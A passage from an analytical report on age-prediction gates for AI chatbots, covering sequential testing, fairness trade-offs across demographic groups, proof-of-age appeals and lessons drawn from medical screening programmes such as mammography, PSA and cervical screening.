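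The requirement helps much less when errors cluster in the same users. Chiu (2026), in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2*, describes a system that reads Reddit users' discussions in rounds and raises an alert if someone seems to be depressed. Chiu had it wait for three confident rounds in a row, so that one emotional post wouldn't trigger an alert. Among 159 people without depression, this cut false alarms only from 17 to 16. Nine of those people scored above 0.90 throughout, and Chiu found that such users wrote sympathetically about depression, so reading more of their posts would only have repeated the mistake.

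In Stewart and colleagues' results, a majority vote over repeated answers would have removed one model's errors but not another's. Google's model answered 27 times about each child, against varied background noise, and misjudged no child in more than half of those answers. Nvidia's model was wrong on 29.7% of its answers about six-second classroom clips and wrong most of the time for 29.6% of the children, so a majority vote would have left its error rate almost unchanged.

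### Users the test can't place

Wald's test decides between two hypotheses, that the user is a typical minor or a typical adult, but some users are neither. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* warns that the test may never reach a decision when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. In the example above, it would reach a decision about an 18-year-old whose cues point each way equally often after 15 cues on average. That user would have a 38% chance of being flagged, far above the 1% the company asked for.

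The company should therefore limit how many cues it collects before trying something else. If an account is still undecided after, say, 30 cues, more of the same evidence is unlikely to help, and it makes sense to offer the user a proof-of-age check.

### How long detection takes

A classifier that eventually identifies every minor can still leave them in the ordinary mode for months. The main public evidence on how quickly ChatGPT identifies minors is a seven-day test by Common Sense Media, in which about 1,000 prompts from testers posing as young teenagers never triggered the teen version. The testers used several accounts registered to 19-year-olds and opened more than 160 new chats during and after school hours.

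Under Wald's test, the testers' statement that they were 13 could be enough on its own to end the test. If a minor were 100 times likelier than an adult to say it, the statement would add 4.61 to the total, more than the upper bound. The ratio is finite because adults can say it too, as these testers did. OpenAI lists "general topics" among its signals, so its classifier may not use direct statements of age, although the model that writes the replies plainly responded to them.

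The test shows little about how many minors ChatGPT eventually identifies. If there were five accounts, a classifier that caught 45% of such accounts within a week would still have a 5% chance of missing all five. The accounts were all in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they may not have been subject to age prediction that week. Common Sense Media has asked OpenAI which accounts are subject to it and how soon the teen protections should start. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, the group that ran the test takes money from industry, including makers of some products it rates, though the group says it keeps full editorial control.

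Fowler argues that seven days is too long to leave a child in the adult version and that OpenAI must either identify teenagers faster or check ages before giving access. The complaint is fair, given OpenAI's promise to default to the safer version when in doubt. But a classifier that flags teenagers faster has less evidence to go on and will flag more adults.

Chiu's system was built to weigh speed against errors. The competition's scoring rule sets a penalty of 1 for missing someone with depression and 0.13 for a false alarm, a ratio of about 7.7. The penalty for a correct alert is almost zero in the early rounds, half the penalty for a miss at round 50, and nearly the full penalty for a miss soon after. Chiu's main entry gave its median alert at round 8 of 500 but caught only 65% of the people with depression. The median covers only the people the system caught, so a company that reports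 a median alert time should also report how many minors its system never flagged.

The competition's rule would suit a gate badly in one respect, because it adds almost no penalty for the first 40 rounds or so, while a minor can see harmful content on the first day. A constant penalty for each day in the wrong mode is simpler and more realistic.

### Which mode to start in

On that basis, a company can compare starting modes by the number of days people spend in the wrong one. The example here uses 1,000 new accounts on the invented service, 100 of them held by minors, and assumes that each account yields one independent cue a day of the kind described above. The table counts only the days before Wald's test reaches a decision, because the errors after that are the same in every row. The last column treats one day of a minor in ordinary mode as equal to eight days of an adult in restricted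 mode.

| Mode while the test is undecided | Minor-days in ordinary mode | Adult-days in restricted mode | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 941 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Restricted | 0 | 5,343 | 5,300 |
| Restricted whenever the total is above zero | 266 | 828 | 3,000 |

If the company has to choose one mode and keep it until the test ends, starting restricted is better when a day of unrestricted access for a minor is at least as bad as 5.7 days of restricted access for an adult. This break-even is lower than the ratio of nine adults per minor because the test clears adults faster than it catches minors. It rises with that ratio. If 60% of minors have already given their true age, there are 22.5 adults for each remaining minor, and the break-even is about 14.

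Letting the mode follow the running total is much better than either, because most people's totals are on the wrong side of zero for only a few days. But users would see the model's behavior change from day to day. Almost a third of adults would be in restricted mode at some point before the test cleared them, and some would take a check to get out of a restriction that was about to end.

Starting accounts in the ordinary mode also has a weakness that the table doesn't show. A teenager whose account has been restricted can open another with a false birth date, which restarts the test from zero. In the example, each new account would give the teenager about nine more days of the ordinary model. Unless the company can link new accounts to old ones, it has good reason to start everyone in restricted mode for the riskiest features, even if it starts them in the ordinary mode for the rest.

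### Switching back and trying again

If a company lifts a restriction as soon as one run fails to flag the account, missed detections accumulate over repeated runs, just as false flags do. The hypothetical classifier used in this report misses 12% of minors in each run, so over 12 independent monthly runs the company would release 78% of them at least once. It should therefore require stronger evidence than one favorable result before lifting a restriction, such as a cumulative score that reaches Wald's lower bound or a successful proof-of-age check.

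Separate cut-offs for entering and leaving restricted mode also stop accounts from switching repeatedly. With a single cut-off at 10%, an account that scores 9%, 11% and 9% in successive months changes mode twice, although the evidence has hardly changed. If the company restricts at 10% and releases only below 3%, the account stays restricted from the second month on. The gap protects minors whose scores dip briefly but also keeps some adults restricted for longer, so the company should tell them how to prove their age instead of waiting.

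Proof-of-age checks need retry limits for the same reason. If a selfie check passes 10% of minors and each attempt is independent, 41% will pass at least once in five attempts. Stewart and colleagues found that retries helped children get past even their stricter rule, which accepts a speaker as over 13 only if two answers agree. In its worst audio result, the rule passed children on 13.8% of attempts, and 23.6% of children passed at least once in three attempts.

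Honest adults need second attempts too, because a dark room or a dirty camera can spoil a photo. A sensible rule would allow one more selfie and then require a different kind of evidence. The company should judge the selfies together instead of accepting the best one. Reaching the selfie limit should never stop someone from submitting a document, or an adult with a young face could be shut out for good.

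### When a user turns 18

Wald's test assumes that the answer stays the same while the evidence comes in, but minors eventually turn 18. If the 100,000 minors on the invented service are spread evenly from 13 to 17, about 20,000 turn 18 each year. The classifier flags 72% of 17-year-olds, so each year roughly 14,400 users who were correctly flagged as minors become wrongly restricted adults. A running total makes this worse because it keeps counting old evidence, such as homework the user did at 15.

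A reliable birth date solves the problem because the company can schedule the change. Without one, the company can give old cues less weight or drop them after a year. Restarting the test from zero would also work, but each restart is another chance to flag an adult by mistake or miss a minor.

OpenAI is gradually introducing automatic moves to the adult version. Besides the week's notice, it sends a reminder around the date of the change and notifies any linked parent. Notifying a parent makes the safeguard stronger than one that relies on the teenager alone, but it doesn't help families who haven't linked accounts. If the move was a mistake, looking up the age category doesn't restore the protections, and the parent may have to link the accounts again even after the teenager has verified their age. A user who has turned 18 can switch the sensitive-content setting back on, but not every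 other teen protection. Opening features more gradually, with the riskiest last, would limit the harm when OpenAI gets the date wrong.

### Whether to stop testing after proof

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has proved it, which greatly helps adults whom the classifier keeps misjudging. Without this rule, someone with an 11% risk of a false flag each month could expect more than one a year, and might have to prove their age after each. The rule is also better for privacy. *A-GE*, whose authors sell a rival method, points out that guessing age from behavior usually means watching people over time, which creates opportunities to build lasting profiles of them.

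But the person using a verified account may not be the person who took the check. If a parent verifies an account and hands the tablet to a 12-year-old, nothing the child writes will bring the restrictions back. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* describes a similar failure without an age check, in which a minor on a shared device inherits an adult profile from earlier use. Ending prediction after the check also makes any mistake in it permanent. If 56,100 minors on the invented service took a selfie check and 10% passed as adults, 5,610 would keep the ordinary model with no further test.

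The company could instead count proof of age as one very strong cue. If 90% of adults and 1% of minors pass a document check, passing it adds ln(0.01 / 0.90), or −4.50, to the total. An account that started at zero would then need at least nine more cues pointing to a minor than to an adult to reach the upper bound. Few adults' accounts would reach it, but one that a child also used every evening might. Restricting that account again would punish an adult who had already proved their age, so the company would do better to ask whether a child uses it and offer the child a separate profile.

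If a company keeps predicting users' ages after they have verified them, it keeps watching people who may have verified to avoid being watched. A company that has promised to end prediction should keep the promise. It could protect its riskiest features by asking for a new selfie before opening them. This would stop a child from using those features on a parent's account, unless the parent took the selfie for them, and the company wouldn't need to examine anyone's conversations.

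## When errors fall unequally on different groups

A classifier that keeps flagging the same adults may be reacting to something they share, such as their age, their job or the way they write. This can be hard to see in the overall error rate. If 2% of adults belong to a group that the classifier flags 60% of the time, instead of the usual 10%, the share of all adults wrongly flagged rises only from 10% to 11%.

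### Who is likeliest to be misread

The direct evidence on adults just over 18 comes from software that estimates age from faces. Hanaoka and colleagues report that, with a challenge age of 25, between 41% and 97% of 18-year-olds would have been asked for more proof, depending on which of the 33 programs in NIST's August 2025 update was used. The evidence from conversation is more limited. Zaman and Garimella put everyone from 18 to 24 in one bracket and tested no minors, so their study can't show how often a model misclassifies an 18-year-old as 17. It is fairly safe to infer that this happens often.

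The evidence about teachers and parents is indirect. Zhang and colleagues designed their system not to mistake parents for pupils, but reported no separate error rate for parents or teachers. A teacher who pastes in thirty essays for marking is harder to classify, because the account then contains a lot of real children's writing.

The concern about people writing in a second language is based only on inference. If they use short sentences and common words, a classifier may judge them younger than they are. It could also judge them older, because people who learned a language in a classroom often write it formally, and several models in Lee's study took a 17-year-old for an adult because of formal writing.

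The concern about adults with intellectual disabilities is also an inference. Some use simple language or talk about things that interest children, and a classifier could easily take either as a sign that the user is a child. NIST's photo collections can't show whether face estimation has the same problem, because they record age and sometimes sex and country of birth, but not disability. A mistake may also hurt these adults more than the average harm used in the cost ratio, since many have spent years objecting to being treated as children.

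### Face estimates by sex and region of birth

When NIST published its first results in 2024, error rates were almost always higher for female faces than for male ones, as they had been in its 2014 tests. The reasons are unknown. In the August 2025 update, 30 of the 33 programs classified girls aged 14 to 17 as 25 or older more often than boys in the same age range. The girls and boys weren't matched by age within that range, but the pattern is similar among 17-year-olds alone. The next table shows the share of 17-year-olds whom six of the programs classified as 25 or older, by region of birth.

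| Program | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 3% | 1.3% | 3% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Regula | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Dermalog | 11% | 29% | 31% | 7% | 5.4% | 6% |
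| Neurotechnology | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12% | 37% | 6% |

No group does worst with every program. Innovatrics' program missed East African girls far more often than the others in the table, Dermalog's did worst on girls from Eastern Europe and East Asia, and Neurotechnology's did worst on East Asian boys. A company therefore can't pick a program by its average and assume the gaps will be small. The margins of error reach five points. The zeros are listed with a margin of zero, which is too small for samples of this size.

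NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. The photographs come from US immigration offices, so the table is a weak guide to teenagers born in the United States.

The newest results suggest that the gaps are narrowing. According to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, a program that ROC submitted for the February 2026 update had the lowest average error yet for South Asian women, at 2.5 years. Biometric Update also reported that by May, the latest programs generally had smaller differences between groups, and Innovatrics had brought its average error for East African men and women below 3.5 years. These gains can't be compared directly with the table, because an average error in years doesn't show how many people end up on the wrong side of a limit.

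The May update also included a program from Entrust that wrongly judged 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men to be too young. Both rates were among the lowest so far, but men were still about twice as likely to be turned away. This fits the results for teenagers, because a program that tends to overestimate the age of female faces will let more girls through and stop fewer women. A company that looked only at complaints from adults would conclude that the program favored women, and would overlook the girls it wrongly let through.

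### Why equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable

Two groups can also get different results from a classifier that works equally well on both. Suppose a service has two groups of 100,000 accounts each. Minors hold 5% of the accounts in the older group and 20% in the younger one, and the classifier has 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity for both groups.

| | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Flags that are right |
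|---|---|---|---|
| Older group (5% minors) | 4,400 | 9,500 | 32% |
| Younger group (20% minors) | 17,600 | 8,000 | 69% |

The classifier is fair by one measure and unfair to the older group by another. An adult in either group has the same 10% chance of a false flag, but about two in three flags in the older group are wrong, compared with fewer than one in three in the younger group.

The conflict follows from the definitions. Wrong flags come from adults and right flags from minors, so within any group

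(1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

where PPV is the positive predictive value. Rearranging gives

1 − specificity = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

If two groups have the same sensitivity and PPV but different base rates, their specificities must differ. For flags in the older group to be right 69% of the time at the same sensitivity, the false-flag rate would have to be (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.3125 / 0.6875) × 0.88, or 2.1%, which is a specificity of 97.9%.

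Chouldechova (2017) published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which is about scores that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Applied to age, their three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that minors have the same average score in both groups, and that adults do too. No classifier can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly.

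Moving the cut-off doesn't solve this problem. With the bell curves used earlier, the company could raise the cut-off for the older group until 69% of its flags were right, but it would then miss 39% of that group's minors instead of 12%. The company would need a better classifier to reach 97.9% specificity without missing more minors.

### Whether cut-offs should differ by group

The company still has to choose which kind of equality it wants. It could restrict everyone whose probability of being a minor reaches the same level, regardless of group, or it could give both groups the same error rates. The table compares these two rules for a cost ratio of 9, using the same bell curves in each group and the best cut-off each rule allows.

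| Rule | Group | Missed minors | Wrongly restricted adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict at a 10% probability | Older | 890 (18%) | 5,960 (6%) |
| | Younger | 1,190 (6%) | 14,760 (18%) |
| Equal error rates | Older | 460 (9%) | 12,350 (13%) |
| | Younger | 1,830 (9%) | 10,400 (13%) |

The probability rule makes fewer errors of both kinds, with about 200 fewer missed minors and 2,000 fewer restricted adults in total. It also treats users the same way if they are equally likely to be minors. Under equal error rates, the company would restrict someone in the older group with a 5% chance of being a minor but not someone in the younger group with a 15% chance, which would be hard to justify to either of them.

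But the probability rule makes an adult in the younger group three times as likely to be restricted, only because so many others in the group are minors. It also makes a minor in the older group three times as likely to be missed. A parent who objected earlier that their child's safety depended on how many adults had signed up could make the same objection here.

When groups differ only in how many minors they contain, the probability rule seems the better default, provided adults can easily correct a mistake and no group's miss rate exceeds a set limit. The argument for equal error rates is stronger when appeals are slow or the restricted features matter a lot, because being mistaken for a minor then does more harm to adults in the younger group.

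The two principles lead to the same cut-off when the only problem is that the classifier's scores for a group are wrong. Suppose second-language writers of every age score half a standard deviation too high, and the share of minors among them is the same as among other users. At the usual cut-off, the classifier would flag 22% of their adults instead of 10%, and 95% of their minors instead of 88%. Raising their cut-off by half a standard deviation would correct the scoring error without favouring the group. It would restore the usual error rates and give people with the same real probability of being a minor the same treatment.

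If only the adults score too high, a separate cut-off can't fix the problem, because bringing their false-flag rate back to 10% would reduce sensitivity among second-language minors to 75%. The company would need evidence that doesn't depend on writing style.

### The trouble with knowing the group

A company can only use separate cut-offs for different groups if it knows which group each user belongs to. It also needs this information to apply the probability rule when base rates differ between groups, because the same score then corresponds to a different probability in each group. A company usually knows a user's country and language setting, but rarely their ethnicity or whether they have a disability.

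Guessing which users have an intellectual disability would make things worse. If 1% of adult users had one and the company built a classifier to find them, with the same 88% sensitivity and 90% specificity, only 8% of the people it flagged would have one. To treat those few better, the company would wrongly label about a tenth of its adult users as disabled.

The law is another obstacle to using separate cut-offs for different groups. EU data-protection law generally forbids companies to process data about ethnicity or health unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act bars businesses from discriminating by sex, race, disability or primary language, among other grounds, so a company that openly used separate cut-offs might face a claim even if it meant them to help. Using the same cut-off for everyone isn't always legally safe either,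 since some laws also cover neutral rules with unequal effects.

A more practical approach is to use group data to test the classifier but not to make live decisions about users. The company can pay volunteers who choose to disclose their first language or disability, run the classifier on their accounts, and look for signals that cause errors. If frequent spelling mistakes push second-language adults over the cut-off, the company can drop that signal for everyone. Volunteers won't perfectly match the service's users, but the company will learn more from them than from an overall error rate, and it won't have to keep group data on anyone else.

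### Who can get a mistake corrected

A classifier can make errors at the same rate in two groups and still leave more people restricted in one of them. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of adults in each group as minors, and 90% of adults in the first group can pass a proof-of-age check but only 50% in the second. After everyone flagged has tried the check, 1% of adults in the first group remain restricted, compared with 5% in the second.

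Adults without a working camera are at risk, as are the groups that the Australian trial warned may lack identification. An adult with an intellectual disability may have documents but struggle with the instructions, or depend on a carer to complete the check. One person can also face several disadvantages at once. The classifier might misread a 19-year-old migrant writing in a second language, the selfie check might underestimate their age, and they might have no document that the system accepts. Ma and colleagues found that research on age checks rarely identifies who is responsible for correcting such mistakes.

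Meta's settlement gives these adults only limited help. The clause that EFF quotes requires a clear way to appeal, a timely decision and a reason for it, but doesn't specify what evidence Meta must accept. The settlement also requires Meta to treat a new account as a teenager's after 14 days if no age check has assessed it, even when the user reports being an adult. An adult who can't complete a check would therefore be restricted even though no classifier misjudged them, so the classifier's error rate wouldn't include them.

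EFF speculates that Meta might accept an account more than 18 years old as evidence that its owner is an adult. That would help a long-standing Facebook user who has no passport, but not one who joined last year. ChatGPT launched in 2022, so none of its accounts are old enough for this method.

New York's rules require companies to offer an appeal, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute also wants support for several methods and a standard for false rejections. A second method helps less if it fails many of the same people as the first. If a selfie check and a document check each fail 10% of adults, the share who fail both could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

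If adults fail both checks, a company can accept evidence that needs neither a camera nor a passport, such as confirmation from a bank or mobile phone company. It could also let a professional vouch for them, or let a carer help them complete the check without taking over the account. Each extra route gives minors another chance to cheat, so the company has to test it like any other check. But a route that passes a few more minors may be worth having if the alternative is to restrict those adults permanently.

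### What outsiders need to see

Companies publish too little for anyone to check most of this. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* found that Meta had disclosed no error rates for its new age-checking system, no breakdown by demographic group and no results near the limits of 13, 16 and 18. Meta also had not clearly explained whether a person reviews flagged cases before the company restricts an account.

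A useful disclosure would report results by group and by year of age, including how many minors and adults were tested and how many the classifier got wrong. The company should also publish how many flagged adults in each group started an appeal, how many finished it, how long appeals took and how many adults were still restricted a month later. If its data on a group comes only from volunteers, it should explain how it recruited them.

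The samples have to be large enough to reveal a difference. A test needs about 700 adults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between false-flag rates of 10% and 15%. A company that tests 50 people with intellectual disabilities and finds "no significant difference" has learned very little. Combinations of groups also matter. Regula's program passed 0.3% of 17-year-old boys born in East Africa and 7% of the girls, a difference that an average for the region would hide.

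A single fairness score can't replace the error rates for each group. NIST (2026) summarizes differences between regions of birth with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics, on which a lower figure means more even results. Among 17-year-old boys in the August 2025 update, a program from Hangzhuo AIlu scored 0.15 and one from Idemia scored 0.75, so AIlu's results were more even. But AIlu's program judged between 34% and 68% of the boys to be 25 or older, depending on where they were born, while Idemia's did so for no more than 3% from any region.

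## What medical screening teaches about running the gate

Publishing error rates helps only if somebody acts on them, and medicine has decades of experience acting on them in screening programs, which have much the same job as an age gate. A screening program tests large numbers of people who feel well, most of whom don't have the disease, and must then decide what to do about those who test positive.

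### Conditions for starting a program

In 1968 Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for screening in a paper for the World Health Organization. HealthKnowledge and PediaNote's *Wilson and Jungner Criteria for Screening* reproduce them. The UK National Screening Committee's *Criteria for a population screening programme*, last updated in 2022, lists 20. The table applies both lists to a gate like ChatGPT's.

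| Wilson and Jungner, 1968 | What the UK version adds | How the gate does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Important health problem | Known frequency and severity | Severe at worst, but nobody has published how often it happens |
| 2. Accepted treatment | Evidence that acting early gives better outcomes | Doubtful, since restricted mode fails some tests |
| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment | Staff and facilities ready before launch | Checks exist, but some adults got stuck in teen mode |
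| 4. Recognizable early stage | Evidence linking the warning sign to serious disease | Possible, if the classifier flags a minor before harm occurs |
| 5. Suitable test | Known spread of scores and an agreed cut-off | OpenAI has published neither |
| 6. Test acceptable to the population | Whole program acceptable to professionals and the public | Civil-liberties groups object |
| 7. Course of the disease understood | Same requirement | Poorly understood, because few data show which teenagers come to harm |
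| 8. Agreed policy on whom to treat | Agreed follow-up and choices after a positive test | "When in doubt" is a policy without a number |
| 9. Cost in balance with other spending | Benefits that outweigh harms such as false positives | Depends on the cost ratio |
| 10. Continuing process | Monitoring plan and quality standards | The classifier reruns, but outsiders can't see the monitoring |

The second row is the most serious weakness. The UK committee wants randomized trials showing that a whole screening program reduces death or illness, and no company appears to have published an equivalent trial for a restricted mode. A company could run one at launch by turning the gate on for a random half of accounts. It would then ask a random sample from both halves to prove their age and compare how often the model had given minors in each half harmful replies. The comparison has to include minors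 the classifier missed, because otherwise a gate that flagged only the safest teenagers would look effective. Leaving half the minors unprotected for a few months is a real objection, but a country-by-country launch also leaves minors unprotected for a time, and it gives the company much less evidence about whether the gate works.

The committee also expects a health service to try prevention and better ordinary care before it screens anyone. For a chatbot, that means making the ordinary model safer when people talk about self-harm. This protects adults in crisis and the minors the classifier misses. Missing a minor then does less harm relative to wrongly restricting an adult, so the company can restrict fewer adults.

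### Ten years of mammograms

Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, analyzed almost three million screening mammograms from 903,495 American women aged 40 to 79. They counted a false alarm when a radiologist called a woman back for more tests and no cancer turned up within a year or before her next screening. False alarms followed 9.0% of standard digital mammograms and 7.6% of the newer three-dimensional kind. A woman's chance of at least one false alarm over ten years of screening was much higher.

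| | Screening every year | Screening every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Standard digital mammogram | 56.3% | 38.1% |
| Three-dimensional mammogram | 49.6% | 35.7% |

Ho and colleagues estimated the ten-year figures with a statistical model because the women had only 3.3 mammograms each on average. The 56.3% is close to the 57.5% that ten independent tests would give at the 8.2% rate for yearly screening. Risk still varied a lot between women. With a standard mammogram every year, the ten-year risk was 74% for women in their forties with fairly dense breasts and 33% for women in their seventies with mostly fatty ones.

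A company should therefore report how many adults its gate restricts over several years, both overall and by group. It can also reduce false flags by testing less often. If the invented service ran its classifier four times a year instead of twelve, at the same 2% false-flag rate and with independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 70,000 adults a year instead of 194,000. Testing less often also slows detection, so it makes sense to test new accounts often and accounts with a long adult record rarely.

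Ho and colleagues cite earlier research showing that radiologists recall about 12% of women after a digital mammogram, and that only 4.4% of the women recalled have cancer. The invented classifier's comparable figure, 49%, is far higher. Doctors can accept a rate as low as 4.4% because a recall leads to more imaging, and most false alarms end there. Only 1.2% of digital mammograms led to an unnecessary recommendation for a biopsy. Surgeons don't operate because of a screening mammogram alone, but a gate that restricts every flagged account acts on the first test.

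### Prostate screening and overdiagnosis

The European Randomized Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer began in 1993. Researchers in eight countries randomly assigned 162,236 men aged 55 to 69 either to repeated offers of a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises with prostate cancer, or to a control group that was not invited for screening. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025) report the results after a median follow-up of 23 years in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*. According to NEJM Clinician, prostate cancer had killed 1.6% of the control group and 1.4% of the screening group, a difference of 22 men in every 10,000.

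Screening also led to 30% more diagnoses. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, Matthew Hobbs of the charity Prostate Cancer UK says that 12 additional men needed treatment for each death prevented. That is about 264 extra diagnoses for the 22 deaths prevented. Many of these men were overdiagnosed, meaning their cancers grew too slowly ever to trouble them. Treatment can't help such men and can leave them incontinent or impotent.

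An overdiagnosed man really has cancer, so he is not a false positive. Screening produced false positives as well. The ASCO Post's *Extended ERSPC Analysis Demonstrates Long-Term Mortality Benefit of PSA Screening* reports that 28% of screened men had at least one positive test and that only 24% of the biopsies found cancer.

A gate can overdiagnose by correctly flagging minors who gain nothing from being restricted, and sensitivity and specificity don't measure this. If a 16-year-old wants help only with chemistry, flagging her is correct, but restricting her prevents nothing. In the worked example behind the cost ratio, restricted mode cut the yearly chance of harmful advice on self-harm from 0.5% to 0.3%. Restricting the 88,000 minors the classifier catches would therefore prevent 176 cases a year, or one for every 500 minors restricted. The service would also restrict about 511 adults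 for each case prevented. Even counting the sexual and violent role-play in that example, more than nine in ten correctly flagged minors would gain nothing in a given year.

Those figures show how many teenagers bear the restrictions for each one who benefits, which matters if restricted mode also refuses harmless health questions. The gate can still be worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance which 176 minors it will help. Age affects the balance too. *Evaluating the Impact of Age on Prostate Cancer Overdiagnosis* (2026) finds that overdiagnosis rises with age because older men are more likely to die of something else first. Similarly, a user who is a month short of 18 has only a month in which the restriction could help.

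Counting detections would have made PSA testing look much better than it is. Ruf and Morgan explain in *Planning, operation and evaluation of screening programmes* that earlier diagnosis lengthens a patient's survival after diagnosis, even if he dies on the same day he would have without screening. Screening also finds slow-growing tumors more easily than fast-growing ones. Age prediction could mislead in a similar way. Minors who write about homework are the easiest to detect and may be the least at risk, so a low rate of harm among flagged minors wouldn't show that the restrictions worked.

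Derek Rosario, a surgeon who advises the UK committee, points out that about half the men in each group died, with no discernible difference in deaths from all causes. This is weaker evidence against screening than it sounds, because with so many deaths, chance could move the difference between the groups by about half a percentage point, more than twice the reduction in prostate cancer deaths. A company that measured teenagers' general wellbeing could miss a real benefit for the same reason, so it should measure the particular harms its restrictions are meant to prevent.

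The balance also improved with time. After 16 years, screening had prevented one death for every 628 men invited and 18 diagnosed. After 23 years, it had prevented one for every 456 invited and 12 diagnosed. But as the surgeon Ben Lamb told the Science Media Centre, doctors have usually changed their practice by the time long-term results arrive. Chatbots change far faster than medical practice, so a company needs outcomes it can observe within months.

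One measure of breast screening is the number of cancers that appear between screenings. A trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women found 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women when AI supported the radiologists and 1.76 when two radiologists read each mammogram without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (cancer.fr, 2026). The gap between 1.55 and 1.76 is about 11 women, so the trial is good evidence that the AI-supported method was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better. A company could compare two classifiers this way by randomly assigning accounts to them and counting the minors it later discovers in each group.

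### Why the sensitive test goes first

England used to begin cervical screening by looking for abnormal cells under a microscope. It now tests first for high-risk types of human papillomavirus (HPV), which cause most cervical cancer. The HPV test misses less disease but flags many more healthy women, because infection is common and often clears by itself.

*Primary cervical screening with high risk human papillomavirus testing* (Rebolj, Rimmer and colleagues, 2019) compared 183,970 women who had the virus test first with 394,577 whose cells were examined first. The virus test was positive for 12.7% of women. Laboratories then examined cells from the same sample, so nobody had to come back for the second test. Only the 4.2% with both the virus and abnormal cells went straight to a colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. The others with the virus repeated the test after 12 months and,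 if necessary, after 24. Those whose infection persisted also had a colposcopy.

| Per 1,000 women screened | Cells first | Virus first |
|---|---|---|
| Referred straight away | 38 | 42 |
| Had a colposcopy in the end | 42 | 68 |
| Had serious precancer or cancer | 10 | 14 |

The women weren't randomly assigned, but adjusting for age, laboratory and local deprivation barely changed the results. The virus test has to be the sensitive one because women it clears aren't tested again for years. At the next round of screening, about three years later, women from the virus-first group had far less serious disease than the others. England has since lengthened the interval for younger women who test negative, according to the laboratory guidance *Cervical screening* (2025).

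A company can copy both parts of this design in its gate. Suppose the invented service lowers its first cut-off so that it flags 95% of minors and 20% of adults. A slower, more careful model then rereads those 275,000 accounts and again flags 90% of the minors and 30% of the adults. The service would act on 85,500 minors and 54,000 adults, giving a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 94%. At that specificity, the first classifier alone would catch only about 82% of minors. The company would check the remaining accounts again a month later instead of clearing them.

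The second stage has its own drawbacks. Reading 180,000 adults' conversations more closely is more intrusive than looking again at a cell sample. Some people also drop out when follow-up is delayed. In the English pilot, 83% of women returned for the 12-month test, and 76% of those due another test at 24 months returned for it.

### What happens after a positive result

Cystic fibrosis is an inherited disease that damages the lungs and digestion. To screen newborns for it, a laboratory first measures immunoreactive trypsinogen in a spot of dried blood. This protein is usually high in affected babies and sometimes high in healthy ones. If the result is above a cut-off, the laboratory runs a DNA test. McGarry, Raraigh and colleagues (2025), in *Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening*, explain that adding the DNA test in the early 1990s let programs lower the first cut-off and find more affected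 babies.

The right first cut-off therefore depends on the second test and how many of those tests a program can run. England sends roughly the top 0.5% of blood results for further testing, and California sends about 1.6%. Queensland sends 2.5% for a test of 50 genetic variants, which is followed by a sweat test, according to *Improving Severe Combined Immunodeficiency and Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening* (2026).

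A second test can also wrongly rule out cases that the first one caught. Sciortino, Graham and colleagues (2024), in *Cystic Fibrosis Screening Efficacy and Seasonal Variation in California*, found 80 missed cases among 7.4 million newborns. In 44 of them, the blood result had been above the cut-off. Early DNA tests looked mainly for variants common in people of European descent, so some programs also referred babies with very high blood results even when the DNA test found nothing. In Victoria, Australia, this caught 18 of 227 affected babies. Requiring a document instead of a selfie from accounts with very high scores would serve the same purpose for a gate.

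Losing track of people after a positive result also makes it harder to measure how often positives are correct. In *The Variation in IRT in Different Ethnic Groups in England*, Greenfield, Tetlow and colleagues (2026) report that cystic fibrosis was confirmed in 678 of the 1,312 babies who screened positive and had a known outcome. That is 52%, well above the European target of 30%. Another 286 babies who screened positive had no known outcome, so the true share could be from 42% to 60%. Among Black African babies, only 2 of 17 positives were confirmed cases. The researchers considered separate cut-offs for ethnic groups but judged them impractical, partly because small groups provide too little data. They recommended telling clinicians about the difference instead.

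California sends each positive result to a service center, which has the baby's doctor arrange a referral to a specialist. A gate needs an equally definite route for the people it flags before launch, with enough staff to run it. Suppose 60% of the invented service's 90,000 wrongly flagged adults try a selfie check and one in ten of them fail. Staff would then have to help 5,400 people. Ten staff handling 20 cases a day each would take 27 working days to reach them all. The company should hire more staff, or launch with a higher cut-off and lower it as the backlog clears.

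### Watching the flag rate

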